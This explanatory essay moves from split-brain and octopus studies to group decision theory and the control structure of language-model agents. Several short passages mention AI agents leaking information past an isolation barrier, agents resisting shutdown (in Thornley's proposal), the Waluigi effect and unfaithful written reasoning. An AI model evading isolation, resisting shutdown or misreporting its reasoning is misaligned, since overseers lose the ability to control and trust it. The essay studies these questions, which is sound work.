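| LJ | Complete cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ has only one result for naming with the left hand because the testers stopped when she insisted that she felt nothing in it. Yet in the other test, responding with that same hand, she had located every touch on it. Her case is hard to reconcile with the claim that it doesn't matter how a patient responds. NR's case is less clear. He named three of five objects with his left hand, and Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it falls just short of statistical significance.

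Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients with complete cuts show no sign of the unified responses that Pinto's team reported. But they tested these patients 6 to 34 months after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients, according to *Discover* magazine, had lived with the cut for decades. Bekir's patients may not yet have learned to compensate. The tests also differed. In one of Bekir's, patients said aloud how many fingers an experimenter held up but never answered with their left hand, so that test can't show whether the left hand would have done better.

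BT's results show that a small part of the corpus callosum can be enough, but not how small it can be. Fernandez quotes a member of the team, Michael Miller, who puts the total at about 250 million fibres. If they were evenly spread, BT would still have about 25 million. Recovery time may also matter, since other patients with only the back part intact had trouble with some tasks when researchers tested them within six months of surgery, while BT had had six years to recover. Nobody tested him soon after surgery, so his brain may have rerouted signals through the remaining fibres, or he may have kept more of them than the other patients did.

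A shared stimulus can also synchronise activity in separated hemispheres. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, while they watched films for fifteen minutes. Activity in the two hemispheres was more synchronised during the films than at rest, including in regions beyond those for sensing and moving. Because the same film can drive both hemispheres, synchronised activity is weak evidence that information is passing between them.

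### Arms that reach on their own

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* puts about 330 million of them outside the brain. An octopus normally reaches for something by sending a bend along its arm towards the tip. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* recounts a 2001 experiment in which German Sumbre and colleagues made a severed arm produce the same movement by applying a short burst of electrical pulses to its nerve cord. The pulses don't specify what each muscle should do, so the arm's own nerves and muscles must produce the sequence of contractions. To direct a reach, the brain has to control only three or four things, such as the direction of the arm's base and the progress of the bend.

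A severed octopus arm can accept a sardine and reject one soaked in bitter quinine. The brain normally regulates this reflex, according to *Designing Brains for Pain*. When researchers removed the upper part of the brain, the animals could no longer reject objects, because the lower part suppressed the reflex. When they left one region of the upper part intact, the animals could reject objects. This suppression resembles how the basal ganglia inhibit movement.

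The octopus's brain seems to send its arms quite general commands. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports that stimulating the highest motor centres made several arms move in the same way, and that researchers couldn't get a particular arm to move by itself. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* suggests that the brain selects a behaviour and broadcasts it, and that each arm fills in the details from what it senses.

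Octopuses can learn to guide a single arm by sight. *Sensorial Hierarchy in Octopus vulgaris's Food Choice* notes this ability, and Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested it in 2011 with a maze that an octopus had to search with one arm. A visual mark showed which of three compartments held food, and octopuses learned to guide the arm to that compartment. Information from the eyes must therefore have affected what the arm did, but it needn't have been detailed. The brain could let the arm explore, then send a signal when the arm reaches the right opening, much as a simple signal could have stopped LB's count.

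An octopus with semi-independent arms may still be one agent rather than nine. Lessons for Robotics compares the arms to the human spinal cord, which can produce rhythmic movements and reflexes with little help from the brain. A severed arm can still reach, which shows that it contains a motor programme but not that it has aims. In the intact animal, the brain apparently chooses the behaviour and the arms control the details of the movement. This gives the brain some of an executive controller's role, even though most of the neurons are outside it.

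### How many agents are there?

Unlike a severed octopus arm, each hemisphere of a split brain can recognise pictures, remember them and choose a suitable response. Volz and colleagues doubt that the right hemisphere could do all this without its own stream of consciousness. They also cite an experiment in which patients searched about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides. People without the operation showed no such gain. The patients' hemispheres must have searched independently, but this doesn't show that there were two conscious agents, because many unconscious processes in a healthy brain also run in parallel.

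The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds. In her account, each hemisphere supports a mind with its own perspective and intentions, but neither mind thinks of itself as distinct from the other, and both use "I" for the whole human being. This explains why patients feel and act like one person in everyday life, and it is consistent with the laboratory results. But it also makes personhood depend on how the minds represent themselves, so someone who identifies a person with a single mind will not accept it.

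Tim Bayne argues that the patient has a single stream of consciousness. He suggests that it switches between the hemispheres as attention moves, so it is never in both at once. This fits experiments in which the two sides respond in turn. It has more trouble explaining the faster searches, unless much of the searching is unconscious.

Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there is no whole number of minds in split-brain patients. Their everyday behaviour seems too well integrated for two minds, but their laboratory results seem hard to explain with only one. It would also be strange if a second mind existed only during the experiments, since flashing a picture on one side would then create a mind. Nagel concluded that the ordinary idea of a single, countable mind doesn't apply to these patients.

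His conclusion is less strange for agency than for experience. On Rovane's account, an agent's boundaries depend on a commitment to reasoning as a unit, and two hemispheres could share that commitment for some projects but not others. A patient might then be one agent when crossing a road and closer to two in an experiment. Even if this is right, we still wouldn't know whether anyone experiences both halves of the visual field together.

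De Haan and colleagues propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to imagine something different for each. Scans might then show which option each hemisphere chose. Two independent choosers with no preference among the options would agree on about a quarter of trials, and on ten trials in a row only about once in a million attempts. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence for two deciders, but agreement would be harder to interpret because two deciders could cue each other.

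### How far the lesson extends

A narrow or indirect channel can sustain unified action if the parts need to exchange only a little information and have time to exchange it. It works less well for detailed information, which is why many split-brain patients can point to a shape on either side of their visual field but can't compare a shape on one side with a shape on the other. The hemispheres also have advantages that other systems may lack. They developed together and usually receive much the same information from the world. They also share a body, which on Korsgaard's argument gives them a practical reason to act as one.

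Another operation, hemispherotomy, removes most of these advantages by disconnecting one hemisphere from the rest of the nervous system while leaving it in the skull. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people who had this operation. The eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to analyse still showed activity in a network associated with introspection. The researchers consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Such a hemisphere can't act on its surroundings, whatever it experiences, so it fails one of List's conditions for being an agent.

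These cases therefore don't show that a thin link will unify systems without a shared body, such as two companies or two programs with separate tools. They also don't show that cutting the main link will keep two parts separate, since information can take other routes, as it has between supposedly isolated AI agents. In the purchasing system, the office manager could block every message between the searcher and the payer, but the searcher could still learn what the payer had bought by checking how many chairs the supplier had left.

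## Can a group of subagents choose as consistently as a single agent?

A subagent is a part of an agent that itself has aims and makes choices, or at least behaves as if it does. An agent made of subagents has to make decisions based on several sets of beliefs and aims, which may conflict. Rovane's joint agents are committed to resolving such conflicts, but they may not succeed. Even if every member of a group is consistent, the group can contradict itself when it votes.

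### Three judges and a broken contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, the builder owes damages if and only if he had a valid contract with the customer and broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
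| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most judges think the contract was valid, most think the builder broke it, and most think he owes nothing. The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same trouble. Suppose a group of at least two people has to judge two separate propositions and also whether both are true, as the court does. No rule for turning the members' judgments into the group's can then meet all of these conditions:

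- The rule works whatever the members think, as long as each is consistent and has a view on every question.
- The members count equally, so nothing changes if two of them swap opinions.
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. This includes negative questions, such as whether the contract was invalid, so a yes can't need more votes than a no.
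- The group answers every question, accepts whatever follows from its answers, and never contradicts itself.

A group can be consistent if it gives up one of the other conditions or leaves some questions unanswered. If Judge 1 decides everything, she acts as an executive controller and the court is as consistent as she is, but the judges no longer count equally. The court can also be consistent without a controller if it votes only on the contract and the breach and lets the law determine whether the builder owes damages. Under this procedure, he does. This gives up the third condition, because the answer to the third question now depends on the votes on the first two.

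The court could instead announce only what all three judges accept. It would never contradict itself, but in this case it would have nothing to announce. Or it could keep majority voting and hope the judges' opinions don't produce a contradiction. If Judge 3 also thought the builder hadn't broken the contract, the majority would hold that the contract was valid, that he kept it and that he owes nothing. Majority voting is always consistent if an odd number of judges could be seated in a single order so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side and all those who answer no are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle.

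Voting on the premises makes the builder pay, although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment on a question can't simply be shorthand for its members' judgments on that question. The procedure also gives Judge 2 a reason to lie, because the court will reach the verdict she believes is right if she votes that the contract was invalid.

### Adding up utilities

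Subagents can also want different things. Economists usually describe a consistent set of aims with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else.

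Suppose a group and all its members satisfy the axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. For two members, leaving out the constant, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. If the group also prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse, the weights can all be positive.

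For example, an office's purchasing system could have one subagent that cares about thrift and another that cares about comfort. The table shows how much each values three chairs, and the weighted sum for each chair when thrift has a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and comfort has the rest.

| Chair | Thrift | Comfort | Sum, thrift 0.2 | Sum, thrift 0.5 | Sum, thrift 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |
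| Mid-range | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ergonomic | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 6 | 4.2 |

With equal weights, the system buys the mid-range chair, which is neither subagent's favourite. It does so whenever thrift's weight is between 1/3 and 5/8. Its choices are as coherent as a single agent's because they follow a single utility function. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the scale of each subagent's numbers is arbitrary. Multiplying all of thrift's numbers by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, so the subagents still have to bargain.

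Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that a weighted sum can't account for fairness. Suppose two subagents share four slices of cake, and each slice is worth as much to them as the one before. The subagent with the higher weight gets all four. If the weights are equal, the group doesn't care how the slices are divided. But this result depends on each slice being worth the same, which is unusual for cake. If n slices are worth √n to each subagent, then with equal weights the group prefers two slices each (√2 + √2 ≈ 2.8) to four for one subagent (√4 + 0 = 2). Ngo's objection is stronger when the subagents can't divide the prize. Many people would rather toss a coin for it than give it to one side, but a weighted sum never ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes.

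### When subagents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also assumes that the members agree about how likely each outcome is. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who may disagree about this and who build a machine to act for both of them. He looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, when each player judges by her own beliefs.

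Suppose Anna and Ben share a van, both want it every Saturday, and a booking program decides who gets it. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, and Ben thinks 20%. If the program tosses a coin, each has a 50% chance of getting the van. If it instead gives the van to Anna when it's sunny and to Ben when it rains, each thinks they have an 80% chance of getting it. Both prefer this rule to the coin toss, even though their forecasts can't both be right.

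Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it maximises a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where E₁ uses the first player's probabilities and E₂ the second's. Because each expectation is an average over what the machine might observe, the machine should respond to an observation by multiplying each player's weight by the probability that player gave to it. If Anna and Ben start with weights of 0.5, a sunny Saturday changes Anna's to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Ben's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so her interests now count four times as much as his.

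A fixed weighted sum can't do this. If Anna's weight is higher, she gets the van in any weather, and if the weights are equal, the weather rule scores no higher than a coin toss.

The shift can become extreme. Suppose Anna and Ben both thought each Saturday's weather was independent of the others, and the first three Saturdays are sunny. Anna's weight is now 64 times Ben's (0.8³ ÷ 0.2³). If it rains on the fourth Saturday, her weight is still 16 times his, and she gets the van again. Ben accepted this rule at the start because he thought the chance of three sunny Saturdays in a row was less than 1%.

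The calculation resembles how a rational person updates her beliefs on evidence, except that here the evidence changes whose interests count, so Anna has in effect won a bet. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that the machine carries out the policy they chose. Without such a machine, Ben would have good reason to back out after the third Saturday.

### A committee with vetoes

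A group doesn't have to combine its members' aims into one ranking. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes what it has only if nobody objects. One member likes pepperoni on a pizza, the other likes mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping.

| Pizza | Value to the pepperoni lover | Value to the mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
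| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will keep whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and turn down a swap for the other. Its preferences are incomplete. If it were indifferent, it would make a free swap in either direction.

Economists often argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose money. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a little for each swap until she is back to her original option with less money. This can't happen to the committee if it accepts only swaps that help at least one member and harm none. Each swap leaves the members better off overall, so no series of swaps can lead back to the start.

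A committee of this kind with enough members can have any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Wentworth suggests that people's choices often depend on their past because people resemble such committees. His main example is a financial market, in which traders refuse deals that would make them worse off. The market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and they will never all agree to change that distribution, because those who would lose wealth would refuse.

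The result shows that a committee can describe these preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent contains one. A woman who can't tell which of two jobs is better may keep the one she has without any part of her vetoing the other. Consistency also depends more on the veto than on the subagents. Under majority rule, three members who each rank the options consistently can still vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

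### Contracts that remove the vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that members of such a committee can do better by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. Their example is a pizza that the two of them, John and David, have to share.

| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
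| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits the pair's preferences. It would have to give all three toppings the same number, but also give pepperoni a higher number than mushroom because both men prefer it.

Suppose that on half the evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If John allows the first swap and David allows the second, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the average rises to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

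The deal is less attractive to David if pepperoni is offered more often. If it is offered on four evenings out of five, the contract lowers his average from 2.6 to 2.2. They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign, so that John is certain to give up his veto but David has only a one-in-four chance of giving up his. They can then expect anchovy on 80% of evenings, the same as without the contract, and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 20%. David's expected average rises from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

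If both men end up without vetoes, the pair's ranking from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, so they choose like a single agent. The post concludes that groups of utility maximisers have an incentive to turn into one, but it also lists weak points in the argument. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find a contract that suits both, although they could perhaps settle the difference with bets or insurance. Also, the two men look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

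### Do incomplete preferences cost anything?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he found that none of them establishes that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences fit a utility function, not about choosing worse strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does concern such strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

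Thornley distinguishes indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. A man who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. But if he is choosing between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle his choice. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) hold that such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to cover them.

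A gap can lead to a loss. The man might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. He had no preference against either swap, but he has lost a dollar. He can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. He would then keep the album. This rule never makes him act against his preferences, at least if his strict preferences are transitive, he knows which trades are coming and he can predict his own later choices.

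John and David can use similar foresight. If they have mushroom and know that someone will offer them anchovy and then pepperoni, they can accept both swaps and end up with a pizza they both prefer. If nobody will offer pepperoni, they can keep the mushroom. They can do this without permanently ranking anchovy above mushroom.

People rarely know which offers are coming, but the pair could still treat accepting anchovy as a gamble on a later offer of pepperoni, and rule it out only if another available choice is better for both of them. Each choice under such a rule might also limit later ones, so that an agent gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. How far this would go depends on how many different choices it faces. The pizza contracts therefore show that a group can gain by filling the gaps in its preferences if its members don't look ahead when they trade, but not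 that every capable group will end up with a single utility function.

Thornley has a practical reason to care about this. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but don't resist being switched off. This proposal would be much less promising if such agents had a strong incentive to complete their preferences.

### Markets, auctions and votes

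Weighted sums also depend on subagents reporting their values honestly. In the office with equal weights, the thrifty subagent could claim that the plain chair is worth 20 to it instead of 10. The plain chair's total would rise to 11, and the office would buy it. In 2025, Ngo proposed a theory called coalitional agency, in which agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete. He argues that the procedures for combining subagents should give each one a reason to be honest, and he suggests separate procedures for beliefs, actions and values.

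For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose the purchasing system needs to know whether a supplier will deliver by Friday. Its subagents trade a ticket that pays $1 if the chairs arrive on time. A subagent that thinks the chance is 90% can expect to profit by buying below 90 cents, and one that thinks it is 40% can expect to profit by selling above 40 cents. The price where trading settles serves as the system's belief. Subagents that predict badly lose money and have less influence on later prices, much as Ben's interests lost weight when his forecasts failed.

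Markets work less well for actions, because a plan usually needs many coordinated steps. Ngo instead has the subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans and keep the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 50 won't exaggerate its plan's value by bidding more than 50, because it would expect to lose money if it won.

Neither procedure works for values, because no later event will show that comfort was worth more than thrift. Ngo proposes that the subagents vote and the system draw one ballot at random to decide. Suppose two subagents with equal votes are planning a holiday. One wants to go to the mountains and the other to the city. Each gives its favourite a value of 1, the other's favourite 0 and the beach 0.8. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 0.5, so both do better by agreeing to vote for the beach. However, subagents that expect such deals may start with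 extreme demands to win concessions.

Ngo suspects that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often settle on something like this combination, but he hasn't proved it and calls the work tentative. The design is attractive partly because its market prices are something like beliefs of the group as a whole, and its vote results are something like goals.

### Wholes and parts of the same kind

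Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues for a mathematical theory that represents agents at every level in the same way. Companies consist of departments, which consist of people, and it can be useful to describe all three as agents. He argues that a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't be enough, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group as one. The theory should also represent aims and beliefs, and describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers had informal knowledge but no common mathematics.

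Kulveit counts a group as an agent if ascribing beliefs and aims to it helps predict what it does, which is close to List's reason for calling firms agents. A comment on *Hierarchical Agency* tries to make this more precise. It ascribes a purpose to a choice only if that choice would be the single best one for an agent with some set of beliefs and aims. By this test, a group can lack a purpose even if every member has one. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss coins, each may have a purpose, such as being unpredictable to an opponent. But the pair has none, because tossing two coins produces each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, and however the pair valued those results, it would do at least as well by choosing the best one outright.

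*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) meets Kulveit's first demand by representing both the parts and the whole as probability distributions over outcomes. An agent in this model favours outcomes to which it gives a high probability, scoring each by the logarithm of that probability. The paper uses this score because language models learn by maximising the logarithm of the probability they give to their training text.

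Suppose two subagents each give the beach a probability of 90%, but one gives the mountains 8% and the city 2%, while the other does the reverse. They could combine their probabilities by averaging them or by logarithmic pooling. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling means multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The scores below are averages, and higher is better.

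| Who decides | Beach | Mountains | City | Score for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second subagent alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Average of the two | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

Both subagents do better in the logarithmic pool than alone, because the pool makes the outcome they both favour more likely. Averaging leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another, and that the same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but for some groups no choice of weights will do so. Even if an agent gains from joining a group, one of its own subagents may lose.

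Lee and colleagues also use the model to explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make the opposite behaviour easier to draw out. If training gives more weight to a friendly component while the language model's overall behaviour hardly changes, components that pull the other way must also gain weight to offset it. They caution that these components needn't correspond to any persona or circuit in a real model.

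The model's main weakness is that it treats predicting an outcome as favouring it, though a forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. Subagents are also too easy to find in the model, because any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. The mathematics describes how subagents would combine if an agent had them, but it can't show that an agent has any.

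### Will one member take over?

Even a fair coalition may not last. A subagent that loses a vote has a reason to break the agreement, and one that wins has a reason to secure its position. The members might also agree to choose a leader at random and pursue only the leader's aims from then on. Critics of coalitional agency think that evolution or training will push agents towards a single purpose anyway. They point to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms specialised for floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. The colony works so well as a unit that describing its members as negotiators wouldn't help predict what it does.

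Ngo replies that subagents do worse by choosing a leader at random than by compromising. In the holiday example, each gets an expected value of 0.5 from a random leader and 0.8 from a compromise. He accepts that coalitions can turn into dictatorships, as countries often do, but thinks that countries which become dictatorships tend to fall behind the others. The comparison with countries is weak evidence about minds. It also doesn't help if one subagent is already strong enough to ignore the rest, because the compromise is better for everyone only as long as the subagents can hold each other to it.

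But a group can have a single purpose without having a single controller. The office that buys the mid-range chair follows one utility function, though neither thrift nor comfort alone determines its choice. The man o' war also has no member that controls the others. So even if groups do come under pressure to act like one utility maximiser, that is no reason to expect them to develop an executive controller.

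### Are the parts really agents?

An agent can pursue a goal without having subagents that pursue goals of their own. A simple chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. Ngo's theory is more plausible for agents that have to form new concepts in unfamiliar situations. Their parts may not share a common set of concepts, and a part that relies on rules of thumb could signal that a clever plan will fail even if it can't understand the plan. Ngo also accepts that subagents can't be divided into smaller subagents forever. A part that spends one second picking up a cup has so little planning to do that it hardly matters whether we call it a planner or a habit.

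A more general objection is that most parts of a mind have no aims in any useful sense. The modules that compete through the basal ganglia send signals of varying strength, and neuroscientists can explain how the strongest signal is selected without assuming that any module has a goal. Ngo can reply that being a subagent is a matter of degree, since he defines one as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent, but someone would still have to show that this description helps in a given case.

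One way to check whether a part is a subagent is to block its usual way of doing its job. If the searcher in the purchasing system can't reach its usual suppliers and looks for others, or asks the planner whether second-hand chairs would do, knowing its aim helps us predict what it will do next. If the payer loses access to its bank account and just stops, we learn nothing more by calling it a subagent than by calling it a module.

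## Where does control lie in an AI agent built on a language model?

Today, the planner in the purchasing system might well be a language model, a program that continues a passage of text by calculating a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. To search for a chair or buy one, the model also needs a runtime, the ordinary software that builds its prompts, stores its memory, runs its tools and determines when it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the word "harness" for much the same thing. Anyone looking for a controller in such an agent therefore has to look at both the model and the runtime.

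### One cycle of the agent

Suppose a language model takes over as planner, and searching, checking and paying become tools that the runtime can run. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The runtime puts together a prompt containing the request for twenty chairs, the purchasing rules, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model continues the prompt. It may write some reasoning first, and then it writes an action in an agreed format, such as a search for office chairs under $200.
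3. The runtime reads the action. If the format is right and the tool is on the permitted list, the runtime runs the search.
4. The search returns three offers. The runtime adds them to the record as text, and the next cycle begins.

*Cutscene Agent* (2026) describes a working system of this kind that makes animated 3D scenes. In each cycle, the runtime adds the scene's current state to the prompt, the model reasons, and a tool makes a change. The runtime then compresses the history and checks whether the work is complete.

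Model and runtime share most of the functions that a single controller might have:

| Function | What the model does | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Interprets the request and breaks it into steps | Repeats the request in each prompt |
| Memory | Uses what is in the prompt and can write notes | Stores the record and selects or shortens what goes into the prompt |
| Permission | Proposes an action or declines to | Holds the list of permitted tools and blocks everything else |
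| Retry | Can respond to an error by proposing another way | Determines how often to repeat a failed call |
| Stopping | Can propose to stop | Ends the run at a fixed limit or when a check succeeds |

The runtime controls permission almost entirely. The model can write that it has authorised a payment of $50,000, but no money moves unless the runtime runs the payment tool. The goal depends more on the model. If the office manager asks for "comfortable" chairs, the runtime only passes on the word, and the model's output determines which chairs count. Either the model or the runtime can stop the agent. In *CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents that edit video by operating a computer, the model can propose "terminate" as an action, just as it can propose clicking or typing. *Cutscene Agent* also gives each of its subordinate agents a maximum number of turns, which applies whether or not the agent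 has finished.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises a European Commission report for crediting AI agents with judgment, and argues that access controls and permissions are what govern their effects on the outside world. Permissions do limit what an agent can do, but they usually leave several options open. If the payment tool accepts any order under $5,000, the model's output still determines which supplier gets the money. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) likewise describes agents as choosing tools from a set that a software framework provides.

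### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between model and runtime after Descartes, who separated mind from body. The name refers to how engineers divide the work, not to a claim about minds.

The paper contrasts this boundary with the layers of control in a brain. Loops in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing, the basal ganglia help choose between behaviours, and the cortex adjusts what these older circuits do without replacing them. Each layer keeps its own internal state, so the neurons that control a leg don't need information about where the animal is going. Prediction evolved as part of this control. A cat, for example, is more likely to catch a mouse if it can predict where the mouse will run.

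Engineers built language-model agents by first training a model to predict text, then adding tools and a runtime to turn its predictions into actions. This works because people's writing already records the results of controlled action. Manuals, code and correspondence show how people divide up tasks and correct mistakes, so a model trained on them doesn't have to learn all of this by trial and error.

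The drawback, according to the paper, is that everything relevant to control has to pass between model and runtime as text. Suppose the payment tool has failed twice and the runtime allows three attempts. The model can't take this into account unless the runtime writes it into the prompt. The runtime, in turn, receives only the model's order for one supplier, even if the model was almost evenly balanced between two. In a brain, by contrast, signals about confidence, arousal and bodily state are continuously available to the circuits that choose actions.

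The paper traces several weaknesses to this channel. Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change what an agent does, even when the task stays the same. A model may seem less capable than it is because its tools suit it badly, so a minor repair to the runtime can produce a large, unexpected jump in ability. The channel also carries readable reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its action.

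There are three designs in the paper, which differ in how much control they leave outside the model:

| Design | In the purchasing system | Claimed advantage | Claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | The model recommends a supplier and a person places the order | People keep the authority to act | Persuasive or mistaken advice can still steer them |
| Cartesian agent | The model proposes an order, and the runtime checks it and pays | Quick to build, easy to log and restrict | Sensitive to its interface, with errors that build up over long tasks |
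| Integrated agent | One learned system determines when to search, what to remember and when to stop | Copes better with disturbances where it gets plenty of feedback | Harder to audit and restrict |

The paper treats these as regions of a continuous range. Its examples of integrated agents include MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict whatever helps it choose a move, and robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Integrated agents need a lot of data and engineering and, according to the paper, are not yet as widely used as agents with a runtime and tools.

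*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports no experiments. It cites research to support its claims that models are sensitive to the format of their prompts, that written reasoning can be unfaithful, and that errors build up when a system learns only from records of what others did. But none of the cited research compares the three designs on the same tasks, so the claim that integrated agents will be more robust in open-ended settings is a prediction. The paper says it is an open question whether keeping control outside the model limits what an agent can do. The comparison with brains can't answer that question because, as the paper acknowledges, brains may be tightly integrated for reasons that don't apply to computers, such as the need to save energy.

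The paper also predicts that control will move from the runtime into the model. Developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own tool use, which teaches them when to stop or how to recover from an error. Such an agent still has a Cartesian cut if the runtime enforces the rules, but the rules may no longer affect its behavior much. For example, a runtime may end every run after 50 turns, while the model always proposes to stop by turn 12. An engineer could test whether the limit determines when the agent stops by lowering it to 40 and checking whether runs still end at the same turn.

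### A shared workspace inside the model

If the model chooses the actions, we can ask again whether one part of it is in charge. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for something like the brain's global workspace inside the company's language model, Claude. Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find out which patterns in these numbers represent something the model could put into words. They developed a tool, the Jacobian lens, that measures how a small change in the numbers at one layer affects what the model is likely to say now or later. For layer ℓ, the lens is the average

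J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. This filters out effects that depend on a single context and leaves patterns that generally make the model readier to say a certain word. Multiplying the residual stream by J_ℓ, and then scoring the result the way the model scores its last layer, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the small combinations of these word patterns the J-space.

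In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials.

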